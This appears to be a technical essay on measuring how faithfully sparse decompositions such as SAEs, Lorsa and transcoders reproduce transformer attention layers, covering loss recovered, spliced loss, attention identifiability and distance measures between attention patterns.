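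*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) gives the losses behind its percentages, which makes the effect easy to see. These are four of its SAEs on attention layers of Pythia-2.8B, whose original loss is 1.9699:

| Layer | L0 | Loss increase with SAE | Loss increase with layer zeroed | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.6 | 0.0125 | 0.0662 | 81% |
| 12 | 75.0 | 0.0117 | 0.0432 | 73% |
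| 16 | 14.6 | 0.0112 | 0.0347 | 68% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 0.0359 | 0.0347 | −4% |

The first three SAEs damage the model almost equally. Higher scores go with slightly more damage because the scores mainly reflect how much each layer matters. The scores are also sensitive to minor differences in measurement because their denominators are so small. A change of 0.001 in the spliced loss moves the score by 1.5 percentage points in layer 4 and by 2.9 in layer 16.

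The last SAE scores below zero, so the model would have done better with the layer's output replaced by zeros. This SAE has only 0.3 features active per token, so at most tokens its output can have been little more than its constant offset. That offset need not equal the layer's true average output, and it was apparently slightly worse than zeros.

Loss recovered is still useful for comparing methods on one layer of one model, where the denominator is the same for every method. Comparisons across layers or models also require the three underlying losses.

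### What attention dictionaries have reported

In 2024 Kissane and colleagues trained an SAE for every attention layer of GPT-2 Small. They also trained one for a layer of Gemma-2B and one for a two-layer model, GELU-2L. Loss recovered is relative to zero ablation:

| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 0 | 3 | 99% |
| GPT-2 Small, 1 | 20 | 78% |
| GPT-2 Small, 2 | 16 | 90% |
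| GPT-2 Small, 3 | 15 | 84% |
| GPT-2 Small, 4 | 15 | 88% |
| GPT-2 Small, 5 | 20 | 85% |
| GPT-2 Small, 6 | 19 | 82% |
| GPT-2 Small, 7 | 19 | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small, 8 | 20 | 76% |
| GPT-2 Small, 9 | 21 | 83% |
| GPT-2 Small, 10 | 16 | 85% |
| GPT-2 Small, 11 | 8 | 89% |
| Gemma-2B, 6 | 90 | 75% |
| GELU-2L, 1 | 12 | 87% |

These results showed that about 20 features per token could replace most of what an attention layer contributes to prediction in a small model. Gemma-2B's SAE recovered less with more than four times as many active features. Larger models might be harder to decompose, but one layer is weak evidence for that, and the score would also be low if removing the layer barely raised the loss.

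Newer work tends to report the loss increase directly. Wang and colleagues measured it over a million tokens for the attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B discussed earlier. At an L0 of 50, their standard dictionary raised the loss by 0.0084, and the one initialized in the occupied directions raised it by 0.0078. At an L0 of 80, both raised it by about 0.006. So a dictionary that misses roughly a third of the output's variance lowers the probability of the correct token by less than 1%.

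The same normalised error can raise the loss by quite different amounts in different layers. The standard dictionaries for layers 7 and 15 had errors of 0.329 and 0.334, but raised the loss by 0.0054 and 0.0084. In layer 23 the error was 0.213 and the loss rose by only 0.0019.

In another experiment in the same paper, Wang and colleagues kept only the directions of greatest variance in an attention layer's output. Keeping 39.1% of the directions recovered over 99% of the loss relative to zero ablation, whereas MLP outputs and the residual stream needed more than 95%. This truncation isn't sparse and has no interpretable parts. Because the average loss depends so little on the remaining directions, an attention dictionary can score highly despite large errors in more than half of the output's directions.

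### Small loss gaps and large capability gaps

An increase of 0.1 on a loss of 2.7 can be significant, because language models improve slowly late in training and the last 0.1 may have taken most of the training compute. Pretraining compute recovered is the share of the original model's total training compute that had been used when its loss equaled that of the spliced model.

Bushnaq and colleagues report it for their four-layer model with all 24 decomposed weight matrices replaced at once. A trained network gives each subcomponent an importance between 0 and 1 at each token, and the rows below differ in how they treat the unimportant ones:

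| Subcomponents used at each token | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| All, each scaled by a random number between its importance and 1 | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A loss increase of 0.01 corresponds to losing the benefit of the last 18% of training compute, and an increase of 0.13 to losing that of the last 73%. Yet the random-mask version, with its increase of 0.13, would have an excellent loss-recovered score. If ablating the matrices left the model guessing uniformly among its 50,277 tokens, the ablated loss would be 10.8 and the random-mask version would recover 98%. Even with an ablated loss of 7, it would recover 97%.

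The 82% figure says little about the sparse explanation, because nothing has been left out except the small remainder by which the subcomponents fail to add up to the original weights. Someone explaining a prediction would use only the important subcomponents, about 205 per token out of nearly 10,000, and that version recovers 12%. The random masks check something in between, namely whether the supposedly unimportant parts can be weakened in arbitrary combinations. (Adversarial masks, chosen to do the most damage, are a harsher test.)

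Few researchers have reported this metric. Bushnaq and colleagues found one other case, an SAE with 16 million features that recovered 10% when spliced into a single layer of GPT-4. They consider their 8% to 27% for a whole model favourable, but note that the comparison assumes both models were trained about equally efficiently. The percentages are also weak evidence about which method is better, because a 67-million-parameter model is much simpler than GPT-4. A spliced model that matches an early checkpoint's loss may not have the same abilities. It may know rare facts that the checkpoint hadn't learned and fail at something easy.

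The fewer tokens depend on a capability, the less the average loss rises when a reconstruction destroys it. Suppose again that multiple-choice answers make up one token in 100,000, and that a reconstruction reduces the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.25, chance level for four options. The loss on those tokens rises by 1.28, but the average rises by about 0.00001. In Wang and colleagues' results, the increase in loss at an L0 of 50 had a standard deviation of 0.00003 to 0.00005 across training runs, so even completely destroying this ability would change the average by less than the normal variation between runs.

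Breaking the loss down by type of text helps because the increase can vary between types. Lieberum and colleagues found that their SAEs raised the loss least on mathematics problems with a very regular format and most on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the SAEs were trained mainly on English text. They also applied SAEs trained on a base model to its chat-tuned version. The loss rose almost as little as with SAEs trained on the chat model, but the comparison was less favourable on FVU. They guess that tuning adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on next-token prediction. If so, an SAE can miss what tuning changed while barely raising the loss.

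### Replacing one layer and replacing them all

When only one layer is replaced, the rest of the original model is intact and can make up for some of the error. When every layer is replaced, each replacement receives inputs distorted by the earlier ones, and it usually wasn't trained on such inputs. At an L0 of 50, the better of Wang and colleagues' dictionaries raised the loss by 0.0044, 0.0078 and 0.0018 in the three Llama layers they tested. If the model's other attention layers were similar and the increases added up, replacing all 32 would raise the loss by about 0.15. The true figure could be well above that, since errors in earlier layers also change where later layers attend.

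Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) encountered this accumulation in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, where they write each weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices. Replacing a single matrix this way could leave the loss almost unchanged, but replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small gave a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning the nonzero entries on 16 million tokens of text reduced it to 3.44.

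The fine-tuning objective rewarded correct prediction of the text, with no term for agreeing with the original GPT-2. Some of the improvement may therefore come from new ways of predicting well, and the loss doesn't distinguish this from restored fidelity. KL from the original would be more informative. Yan and colleagues' comparison model illustrates the problem. It was trained from scratch with about as many nonzero weights and reached almost the same loss (3.45) as the fine-tuned replacement. Yet on two of four tasks, removing the parts that the same kind of analysis had identified as important barely hurt this model or even helped it, while the replacement got worse on all four.

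Another measure of whole-model fidelity is how often the original and replacement models have the same most likely next token. Cross-layer transcoders are sparse replacements for MLP layers, with features that can write to several layers. Barez and colleagues report that when these replaced all MLP layers, the top prediction matched on only about 50% of prompts, even though the attention layers were unchanged.

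Attribution graphs avoid this damage by using a local replacement model, built for one prompt. It freezes the attention patterns from the original run and adds error terms for whatever the transcoders miss. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, this model matches the original exactly because the error terms correct for everything the replacement gets wrong. The match is therefore not evidence of fidelity. For a decomposition that computes its own attention patterns, the informative measurement is the loss with every layer replaced, no error terms, and nothing frozen. The Lorsa-based replacement models for Qwen3-1.7B, which OpenMOSS calls Complete Replacement Models, have the parts needed for this test. Splicing in only one layer's reconstructed attention pattern isolates that layer's routing more cleanly.

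### Comparing methods at matched loss

Spliced loss also determines which other comparisons are fair. Researchers often ask how few units of a decomposition suffice for some task, and they score the selected units, or circuit, relative to the full replacement. If a replacement keeps only half of the original's performance on the task, a circuit that preserves 90% of the replacement's performance has 45% of the original's. Another circuit might preserve 80% of a nearly perfect replacement's performance and score lower, even though it has almost 80% of the original's. Yan and colleagues therefore compare circuits only between replacements whose losses differ by at most 0.001. The standard version of Bushnaq and colleagues' method, trained on output KL, never reached the required loss on the single matrices tested, so Yan and colleagues used a version trained on local reconstruction instead.

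The training objective also affects comparisons of loss. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers of their model, their method raised the loss less than transcoders did at every sparsity they compared. But they had trained their method on the model's final output and the transcoders on each layer's activations. When the objectives matched, their method no longer did better at every sparsity, although it still degraded less than transcoders when evaluated on an objective other than the one it was trained on.

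A tolerance of 0.001 is strict for a whole model but loose for one attention layer. Wang and colleagues' two dictionaries differ by just under 0.001 at an L0 of 40 and by less at every higher L0, so this rule would always count them as matched, even though the standard dictionary has far more features that never activate. In layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B, 0.001 is about 3% of the layer's total contribution to the loss. For attention layers, it would make more sense to set the tolerance as a share of the loss increase from mean ablation, and to match KL as well, since two replacements with equal loss may make errors on different tokens.

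## Why correct outputs do not establish correct routing

Suppose an attention head reads from three source tokens with scalar values 1, 1 and 0. The original head gives these tokens attention weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a replacement gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Both output 0.9, so the reconstruction error is zero and splicing in the replacement changes neither the loss nor any prediction. But the replacement has moved 70% of the attention from the first token to the second.

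If the first token's value is changed to 0 and the keys stay the same, both attention patterns also stay the same, because they depend only on queries and keys, but the original now outputs 0.1 and the replacement outputs 0.8. So output error can reveal misplaced attention if the data include inputs where the confused tokens have different values. But if such an input comes up once in 10,000 tokens, its squared error of 0.49 adds only about 0.00005 to the MSE.

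Ordinary text often contains tokens with nearly equal value vectors. A surname may occur three times on a page, and a head that copies only the name can attend to any of the three and produce the same output. If the original head attends to the latest mention and its replacement attends to the first, the replacement produces the correct output despite incorrect routing.

### How many patterns give the same output

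Let $a$ be the weights that one token gives to its $n$ source tokens, and let $V$ be the matrix whose rows are their values, with rank $r$. A changed pattern $a + \delta$ gives the same output, and still sums to one, if

$$\delta^\top V = 0, \qquad \delta^\top \mathbf{1} = 0$$

These conditions are at most $r + 1$ independent equations in $n$ unknowns, so at least $n - r - 1$ independent changes satisfy them. The opening example has $n = 3$ and $r = 1$, which leaves one such change, moving weight between the first two tokens. With 1,024 source tokens and a head dimension of 128, the rank is at most 128, so there are at least 895 independent changes.

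Brunner, Liu and colleagues proved this in *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) with the head dimension in place of $r$, which gives the same bound or a weaker one. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. The new weights must also be nonnegative. Since a softmax never produces an exact zero, a small enough step is always possible in any permitted direction, but the attention pattern limits the size of the step. In the example, up to 0.8 of the weight can move from the first token to the second, but only 0.1 can move the other way.

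A head that puts nearly all its attention on one token may be unable to move much of it without noticeably changing the output. It can do so only if that token's value is close to a weighted average of other tokens' values, as with the repeated surname. Outputs therefore tend to constrain attention more in a sharply focused head than in one that spreads its attention widely.

Brunner and colleagues worked with BERT, in which every token reads the whole text. In a model that reads left to right, the token at position $i$ has only $i$ source tokens, so with a head dimension of 128 the bound does not guarantee that the attention weights of the first 129 tokens can change without changing the output. For a Pythia-160M head, with dimension 64, the last token in a context of 256 has at least 191 independent changes that leave the output the same.

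The true number of attention changes that preserve the output can exceed this bound, because trained values may vary less than their dimension allows. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) gave a small transformer 512-dimensional values, which could in theory make attention identifiable for texts of up to 512 tokens, but it was identifiable only up to about 380. They attribute this to words in the same text having related meanings, which makes some values combinations of others. The bound also counts only changes that leave the output exactly the same. A decomposition with an FVU of 0.1 matches the output only approximately, so it allows many more changes.

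To deal with the ambiguity, Brunner and colleagues proposed effective attention, which removes the part of the attention pattern that doesn't affect the output. In BERT, it equals ordinary attention for texts shorter than 64 tokens (the head dimension), and the correlation between the two falls as texts get longer. BERT's middle layers attend heavily to a separator token, but this peak disappears in effective attention, which suggests that the heads were moving nothing useful from that token.

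However, effective attention, like the output, can't distinguish a replacement from the original when their patterns differ only in ways that don't affect the output. In the opening example, it is (0.45, 0.45, 0) for both patterns. These weights don't sum to one, and in other cases some are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) therefore defines a variant, "efficient attention", that remains a probability distribution. But any quantity determined by the output and the values will still be identical for two such patterns.

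### What one set of weights rules out

Bhardwaj and colleagues objected that attention weights cannot be chosen freely, as the argument so far requires, because a head has to compute them from queries and keys. The scores for a whole text form a matrix whose rank is at most the key dimension, 64 in their model, so the head can produce an alternative set of patterns only if it can come from scores within that limit. They trained a sentiment classifier on film reviews, took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens, and built 1,000 alternatives for each by Brunner's method. Every alternative required scores of a higher rank than the head could produce.

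That evidence is weaker than it looks because the alternatives were generated at random. A random matrix nearly always has full rank, so the search would probably have missed low-rank alternatives even if there were many. The paper concludes only that attention weights are more identifiable than people had thought.

A rough count shows how much freedom the attention patterns have once the outputs are fixed. For a text of $n$ tokens, each able to attend to all the others, and a head whose keys and values both have dimension $k$, scores of rank $k$ can vary in $k(2n - k)$ independent ways. Of these, $k$ only add the same vector to every key, which does not change the softmax. Matching the outputs removes another $nk$. This leaves $k(n-k-1)$, compared with $n(n-k-1)$ when the patterns are free. For 128 tokens and dimension 64, these are 4,032 and 8,064, so the rank limit removes half the freedom.

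Much more of it disappears because one set of query and key weights must serve every text. Ignoring position encoding, the matrix $W_{QK}$ of a Pythia-160M head has $64 \times (2 \times 768 - 64) = 94{,}208$ free numbers. Each reading token supplies up to 64 equations, one for each dimension of the head's output, so about 1,500 tokens supply as many equations as there are unknowns. He and colleagues drew the training data for Lorsa from 800 million tokens. If a replacement head used the original's values and matched its output exactly on that much varied text, its attention would very likely be right almost everywhere. (Counting equations doesn't prove this, since isolated alternative solutions could exist.)

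A sparse decomposition can closely match an attention layer's outputs without attending to the same positions. Its outputs are inexact, and a replacement layer learns its own values, so a mistake in what a unit copies can offset a mistake in where it attends. Training also compares only the sum over all the active units with the original output. If a surname appears twice and the values at the two mentions are always nearly the same, the outputs can't show which mention a head reads, however much text is tested.

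### The dispute over attention as explanation

In 2019, before work on sparse decompositions of attention layers began, researchers debated a related question, whether attention weights explain a model's prediction. Many papers had presented them as an explanation. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that, if so, very different attention weights should lead to a different prediction. The paper mainly tested recurrent networks on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. These networks read a text word by word and then take one attention-weighted average of the results.

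"Attention is not Explanation" first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient of the prediction and the effect of deleting the word. The rank correlation with gradients was modest, for example about 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. It was about 0.65 on both for a simpler network that processes each word separately before averaging.

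"Attention is not Explanation" reports experiments that changed the attention weights of a trained network and held everything else fixed. Randomly shuffling the weights often barely changed the prediction. For each text, the paper also searched for very different attention patterns that kept a classifier's prediction within 0.01 of the original. In one negative review, the network attended to "waste", but a pattern focused on "was" gave essentially the same prediction. Such patterns existed for many texts in every dataset, though not all. When a network had detected diabetes in a patient's hospital records, moving its attention tended to change the output, probably because only a few words in those records indicate the disease.

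These classifiers are an extreme case of the counting argument. A yes-or-no prediction depends on the averaged vector along only one direction, so in effect $r = 1$. The average IMDb review in their data has 179 tokens, which leaves 177 independent ways to change the attention without changing the prediction at all. An attention layer in a language model must produce a whole vector, which constrains its attention far more.

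Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this experiment had detached attention from the network that computes it. Nobody had shown that any trained model would produce those alternative patterns, let alone that a single model would produce them for all texts. They also argued that attention may provide one explanation among several, so the existence of another doesn't make it false.

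Some of Jain and Wallace's original tests were uninformative. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks with uniform attention, performance on news topics hardly fell (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one dataset), so the attention patterns there couldn't have mattered much. When they trained the ordinary network from eight random starting points, attention for patients without diabetes already varied a good deal between runs, which makes the divergent patterns that Jain and Wallace's search found for this group less surprising.

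In their main experiment, they trained an adversary, a complete network rewarded for making the same predictions as the original while attending differently. They then tested whether each network's attention was useful outside that network, by using it to weight the words in a simple model that processes each word without its context. The table gives results for one setting of the adversary. The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The divergence between the two networks' attention can't exceed 0.69.

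| Dataset | Original network | Adversary | Divergence in attention | Simple model, original's attention | Simple model, adversary's attention | Simple model, uniform weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.690 | 0.646 | 0.753 | 0.503 | 0.404 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.938 | 0.576 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.873 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.623 | 0.824 | 0.592 | 0.812 |
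| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.905 | 0.615 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.863 |

On IMDb, the adversary classified reviews as well as the original model did, though its attention differed from the original's by almost as much as the scale allows. So using one set of weights for every text does not by itself prevent very different routing, at least when the output is a single number. But on IMDb and SST, the simple model did worse when guided by the adversary's attention than when it treated all words equally. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the ordinarily trained model had learned something real about which words matter.

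The adversary's attention may also have given poor guidance because its recurrent part carried information about "waste" to "was" before the attention step read it there. The attention would then accurately describe how the adversary works but be useless to a model that processes "was" by itself. A replacement layer can't move information in advance like this, because it receives the original model's residual stream. But earlier layers of the original may have copied the same information to several tokens, and the replacement can read it from any of them.

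*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the trained adversary to question answering and inference, but the adversary did not produce different attention on those tasks. The question-answering result fits the counting argument, since an answer that has to name a particular word constrains attention more than a yes or no. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) points out that the adversary must copy even the original model's mistakes, which may push it towards similar attention. It adds that without knowing the plausible explanations for a dataset, one can't tell whether a very different attention pattern is a false explanation or a second valid one.

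Whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one accepts as an explanation, and there may well be several. Fidelity metrics mostly avoid this problem because an original head has exactly one attention pattern on a given input. A replacement that attends elsewhere misrepresents where the original attended, even if it is a good way of computing the output.

An attention pattern that looks sensible to people is also weak evidence of correct routing. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) describes a way to train models so that their attention avoids a chosen set of words, and people found the resulting attention maps believable as explanations.

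### Lorsa with the original queries and keys

He and colleagues ran an experiment that bears directly on whether output error favours the original routing. They trained Lorsa, their replacement layer, with three treatments of its query and key weights:

| Query and key weights | FVU |
|---|---|
| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original at the start, then trained | 11.2% |
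| Copied from the original and held fixed | 12.4% |

They infer that Lorsa learns queries and keys containing information that the original weights lack. In one sense this can't be right, because the original queries and keys, together with the original values and output matrix, produce the layer's output exactly. The fixed version's 12.4% error comes from having to reproduce that output with a limited number of active one-dimensional units.

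On a more charitable reading, the original layer may spread one unit of behaviour over two heads, so that the unit's pattern is a mixture of theirs. A Lorsa unit restricted to one original head's pattern couldn't represent that mixture, but trained queries and keys could learn it. They would then split the layer's routing into finer parts than its heads do, which is the purpose of Lorsa.

Training on output error can move a unit away from the correct attention pattern. Suppose the original head puts 0.6 of its attention on a surname and 0.4 on the first token of the text. Along one output direction, the surname's value is 10 and the first token's is 0, so the head writes 6. A Lorsa unit reads the surname correctly as 10 but misreads the first token as −1, because the single direction it reads along picks up something unrelated there. With the original pattern, the unit writes 5.6. If it shifts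 its attention to about 0.64 and 0.36, it writes 6, which matches the original head. Training therefore favors the second pattern, although the first was correct and the mistake was in the value.

The 1.2-point gap could come from either effect. Lorsa also normally has eight times as many sets of query and key weights as the original layer has heads, so if the fixed version filled the extra sets with copies, it had far fewer distinct patterns available than the trained versions. This probably matters less than it appears to, because in the sharing experiment the error stayed about the same until there were fewer sets than original heads. A cleaner test would let each unit in the fixed version mix the original patterns, as multi-token transcoders do. If mixing closed the gap, the charitable reading would look right; otherwise, some of the improvement would have to come from patterns that the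 original heads cannot supply.

Of the three versions, the one guaranteed to use the original's attention patterns has the highest error, so someone choosing by FVU would reject it. The two trained versions have almost the same error, but FVU doesn't measure whether they attend to the same tokens.

These results come from the first version of the paper, which He and colleagues later revised for ICLR 2026. Since then, initializing from the original weights has become the usual advice, and OpenMOSS "highly" recommends it in the documentation for its training software. Wang and colleagues initialize each group of Lorsa units from the queries and keys of one original head, and initialize the units' value and output directions in the subspaces that head uses. Far fewer units stayed inactive and the error fell, but they introduced both initializations at once, so either could be responsible. They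 did this to improve training, and no term in the loss keeps the weights near their initial values. But their Lorsa has one group per original head, so one can at least compare each group's pattern with that of the head it came from.

### Removing most of the attention edges

Training can change where a model attends with little effect on how well it performs. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) tests the effect of letting the queries and keys learn faster. On a question-answering task, a measure of how strongly attention concentrates on relevant tokens rose from 12.7 to 43.0, while the task score rose only from 56.1 to 56.9.

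Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, take this much further. They start from a finished language model and continue training it to use as few attention edges as possible, an edge being one token reading from another through one head. For every pair of tokens, the query and key also determine the probability that a gate is open:

$$g_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j)\big), \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} g_{ij}\, a_{ij}\, v_j$$

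where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A closed gate removes the edge completely, whereas a softmax can only make a weight small. Training minimises the expected number of open gates on the condition that the loss stays below a target, and it automatically relaxes the pressure for sparsity whenever the loss rises too high.

| Model | Original loss | Target | Final loss | Edges left |
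|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 3.501 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.24 | 2.29 | 2.287 | 0.44% |

The loss is nearly unchanged, though OLMo's rise of 0.05 could correspond to a fair amount of pretraining. OLMo's scores on various benchmarks stayed close to the original's. The remaining attention is extremely sparse. GPT-2 processed texts of 64 tokens, which contain 2,080 pairs of a reading token and a source token. If the percentage refers to those pairs, an average head uses about five of them per text and reads nothing for most tokens.

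Many of the other 99.6% or more of the edges may have been idle, but that doesn't establish that all of them were, or that the procedure has uncovered the model's real routing. An ordinary head's attention weights must sum to one even when it has nothing to move, so it often leaves most of the weight on an attention sink, as BERT does with its separator token. A gated head can close its gates instead, because its remaining weights don't have to sum to one. Some of the original routing may also survive in the sparse GPT-2. On a copying task, the heads that matter show the pattern of induction heads, which the original model is known to use.

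Other evidence points to new routing. Draye and colleagues report that circuits explaining 90% of a model's behaviour on a task need up to four times fewer heads in the sparse models, and up to a hundred times fewer connections. If training had only removed unused edges, the same few heads should have been enough in the original model. They were not, which suggests that training concentrated work that the original spreads over many heads. In a toy model that adds two-digit numbers, both versions get the sum right, but the ordinary version spreads information about each digit over all the positions, while the sparse version uses a small circuit that can be traced by eye.

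The training objective doesn't favour the original routing, and for GPT-2 all the weights could change. An additional term penalised differences between the sparse model's predictions and the original's. This is stricter than matching the loss, but it too applies only to outputs. Draye and colleagues present the method mainly as a way to make models easier to interpret. New routing is not a problem for that purpose, but it is a problem if someone reads the sparse model's circuit as an account of the original model.

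One could check this by applying the sparse model's gates to the original weights without further training. If the original model's loss stayed the same with 99.8% of its edges closed, it was not using those edges. If the loss rose sharply, the later training must have moved their function to other parts of the model.

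## Agreement of attention patterns

An attention layer's output only partly determines its attention pattern, so the next step is to compare the patterns themselves. This is straightforward if the decomposition computes its own patterns and keeps the original heads. One runs the decomposition and the original layer on the same text and measures how far apart their attention weights are for each query token. But the same two patterns can look close or far apart depending on which of the usual distance measures is used.

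### Three distances

Let $a_j$ be the weight that the original head gives to source token $j$ from one reading token, and $\hat a_j$ the weight that the decomposition gives it. The total variation (TV), the KL divergence and the normalised squared error (NSE) are

$$\text{TV} = \frac12\sum_j |a_j - \hat a_j|, \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_j a_j \ln\frac{a_j}{\hat a_j}, \qquad \text{NSE} = \frac{\sum_j (a_j-\hat a_j)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

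Total variation is the share of attention that would have to move for one pattern to become the other, so it runs from 0 to 1. KL is computed as it is for predictions, but over source tokens instead of words, and has no upper limit. The squared error can also be divided by the variance of the weights, as in FVU. This makes little difference for a focused head in a long text, but gives a much larger number for a head that attends almost evenly.

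| Original | Decomposition | TV | KL | NSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.70 | 1.46 | 1.48 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.85, 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.49 | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 tokens at 0.001 each | half at 0.0019, half at 0.0001 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The first row is the three-token example, where both patterns gave the same output. The third and fourth rows use the same two patterns, with the original and the decomposition swapped. KL is higher when the decomposition puts almost no weight on a token that the original attends to than when it attends to an extra token.

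The last row has an NSE of 0.81 only because its denominator is tiny. Summing the numerators and denominators over a whole text before dividing lets the sharply focused reading tokens dominate the result. Pooling the second and last rows this way gives an NSE of 0.007, although one of the two reading tokens has almost half its attention in the wrong place. The average total variation for the two tokens is 0.25.

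Total variation also limits the error in the output. In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Gibson (2025) shows that a wrong pattern can change a head's contribution to a neuron by at most the total variation times the difference between the largest and smallest contributions from the source tokens. So if the values are right, a close match between patterns guarantees a good output. The output can also be good when the patterns differ, as in the three-token example, where the limit is 0.7 and the actual error is zero.

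### Why not compare the scores

Comparing the scores that determine the weights, instead of the weights themselves, mostly penalizes differences that have no effect. For example, if a head's scores for four tokens are 8, 7, −3 and −6, the first two tokens get weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and the others get almost nothing. Small changes to the last two scores would barely affect the weights.

| Scores in the decomposition | Squared error in the scores | TV between the patterns |
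|---|---|---|
| 8, 7, −6, −3 | 18 | below 0.0001 |
| 7, 8, −3, −6 | 2 | 0.46 |

The first decomposition has nine times the error of the second, but its attention pattern is essentially perfect. Much of the variation in a head's scores is among low scores that the softmax turns into weights near zero, so most of the variation in its queries and keys has no effect on anything later in the model. Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) call this attention-irrelevant variance in *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*.

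Another part of the scores cancels altogether. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) splits each query and key into an average over tokens and a part specific to the token, which divides the score into four terms. Leaving aside the constant $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$,

$$q_i\cdot k_j = \bar q\cdot\bar k \;+\; \bar q\cdot\tilde k_j \;+\; \tilde q_i\cdot\bar k \;+\; \tilde q_i\cdot\tilde k_j$$

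where the bars mark averages and the tildes mark specific parts. The second term is high for source tokens that the head favours whatever the reading token is, and the fourth is high for particular pairs of tokens. The first and third are the same for every source token, so they cancel in the softmax, and a decomposition could get both completely wrong without changing a single weight. (In models that rotate queries and keys, these two terms vary with distance and no longer cancel exactly.) Subtracting each reading token's average score before the comparison removes them, but it leaves all the variation among the low scores.

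A dictionary trained to reconstruct queries and keys can have a small reconstruction error and still distort the attention pattern. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* describes SAEs trained on the queries and keys of single heads. The test prompt was "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", where an induction head should attend to the "urs" after the earlier "D". In a two-layer model, the probability of "urs" as the next token was 0.88 with the reconstructed pattern, compared with 0.89 originally. For an induction head in GPT-2 Small, the SAE on the queries recovered 97.6% of the loss, but attention to "urs" fell from 0.63 to 0.13. The total variation distance between the original and reconstructed attention patterns was therefore at least 0.5.

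On this one prompt, a high loss-recovered score accompanied a badly wrong attention pattern. The modified model could still continue repeated random sequences very well, but that gives little reassurance about this head because GPT-2 Small has several other induction heads.

### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention on the first token whenever they have no information to move. Suppose a head and its replacement both put 0.95 on the first token, but the head puts the remaining 0.05 on "Sally" and the replacement puts it on "feeling". The two patterns agree only on this attention sink, yet the total variation is 0.05 and the normalised squared error is about 0.006. Excluding the first token and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to one raises the total variation to 1.

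KL would be infinite here, because the replacement gives "Sally" no weight. A real softmax always leaves a little weight on every token. If each pattern leaves 0.0001 on the token that the other attends to, KL is about 0.31, which is harder to overlook than a total variation of 0.05. KL still doesn't distinguish a disagreement about a small part of the attention from one about all of the attention that affects the output.

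Excluding the sink also hides differences in how strongly the head acts, which depends on how much attention the sink receives. If the original head puts 0.95 of its attention on the first token, and a replacement puts only 0.5 there but divides the rest in the same proportions as the original, the distance between them is zero once the sink is excluded. Yet the replacement copies ten times as much from the other tokens.

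Features of the query token may well control how much attention goes to the sink. Wynroe and Sharkey found a query feature that was active very often and whose examples were hard to interpret at first. In several heads, one of the key features it interacted with most strongly was active only on the beginning-of-text token. They suggest that the query feature works as a flag for turning heads off. It is therefore better to report the difference in sink weight separately from the distance between the remaining attention weights after rescaling.

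Rescaling also magnifies weights that don't matter. Take a head that puts 0.999 on the sink at 99 reading tokens and 0.1 at one. If a replacement is completely wrong about the remainder at the 99 and exactly right at the one, the average distance is 0.99, even though the replacement is right whenever the head does anything. A weighted average avoids this:

$$\frac{\sum_i (1-a_{i,\text{sink}})\,\text{TV}_i}{\sum_i (1-a_{i,\text{sink}})}$$

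Here $\text{TV}_i$ is the distance between the rescaled remainders at reading token $i$. In the example, the weighted average is about 0.1. This average gives almost no weight to reading tokens where the original head is off and the replacement is on, so one still needs the difference in sink weight to detect them.

All this requires knowing which tokens are sinks, and they are not always the first. In BERT, a separator token plays the role. Weighting attention by the size of the value vectors avoids having to name them:

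$$b_j = \frac{a_j\,\lVert W_O v_j\rVert}{\sum_l a_l\,\lVert W_O v_l\rVert}$$

Suppose the first token's value, after the output matrix, has length 0.1, and the values of "Sally" and "feeling" have length 2. The original's weighted pattern is then 0.49 on the first token and 0.51 on "Sally", while the replacement's is 0.49 on the first token and 0.51 on "feeling". Weighting raises the total variation from 0.05 to 0.51 and doesn't require a definition of a sink. Both patterns should use the original's values so that errors in the replacement's values don't affect the comparison.

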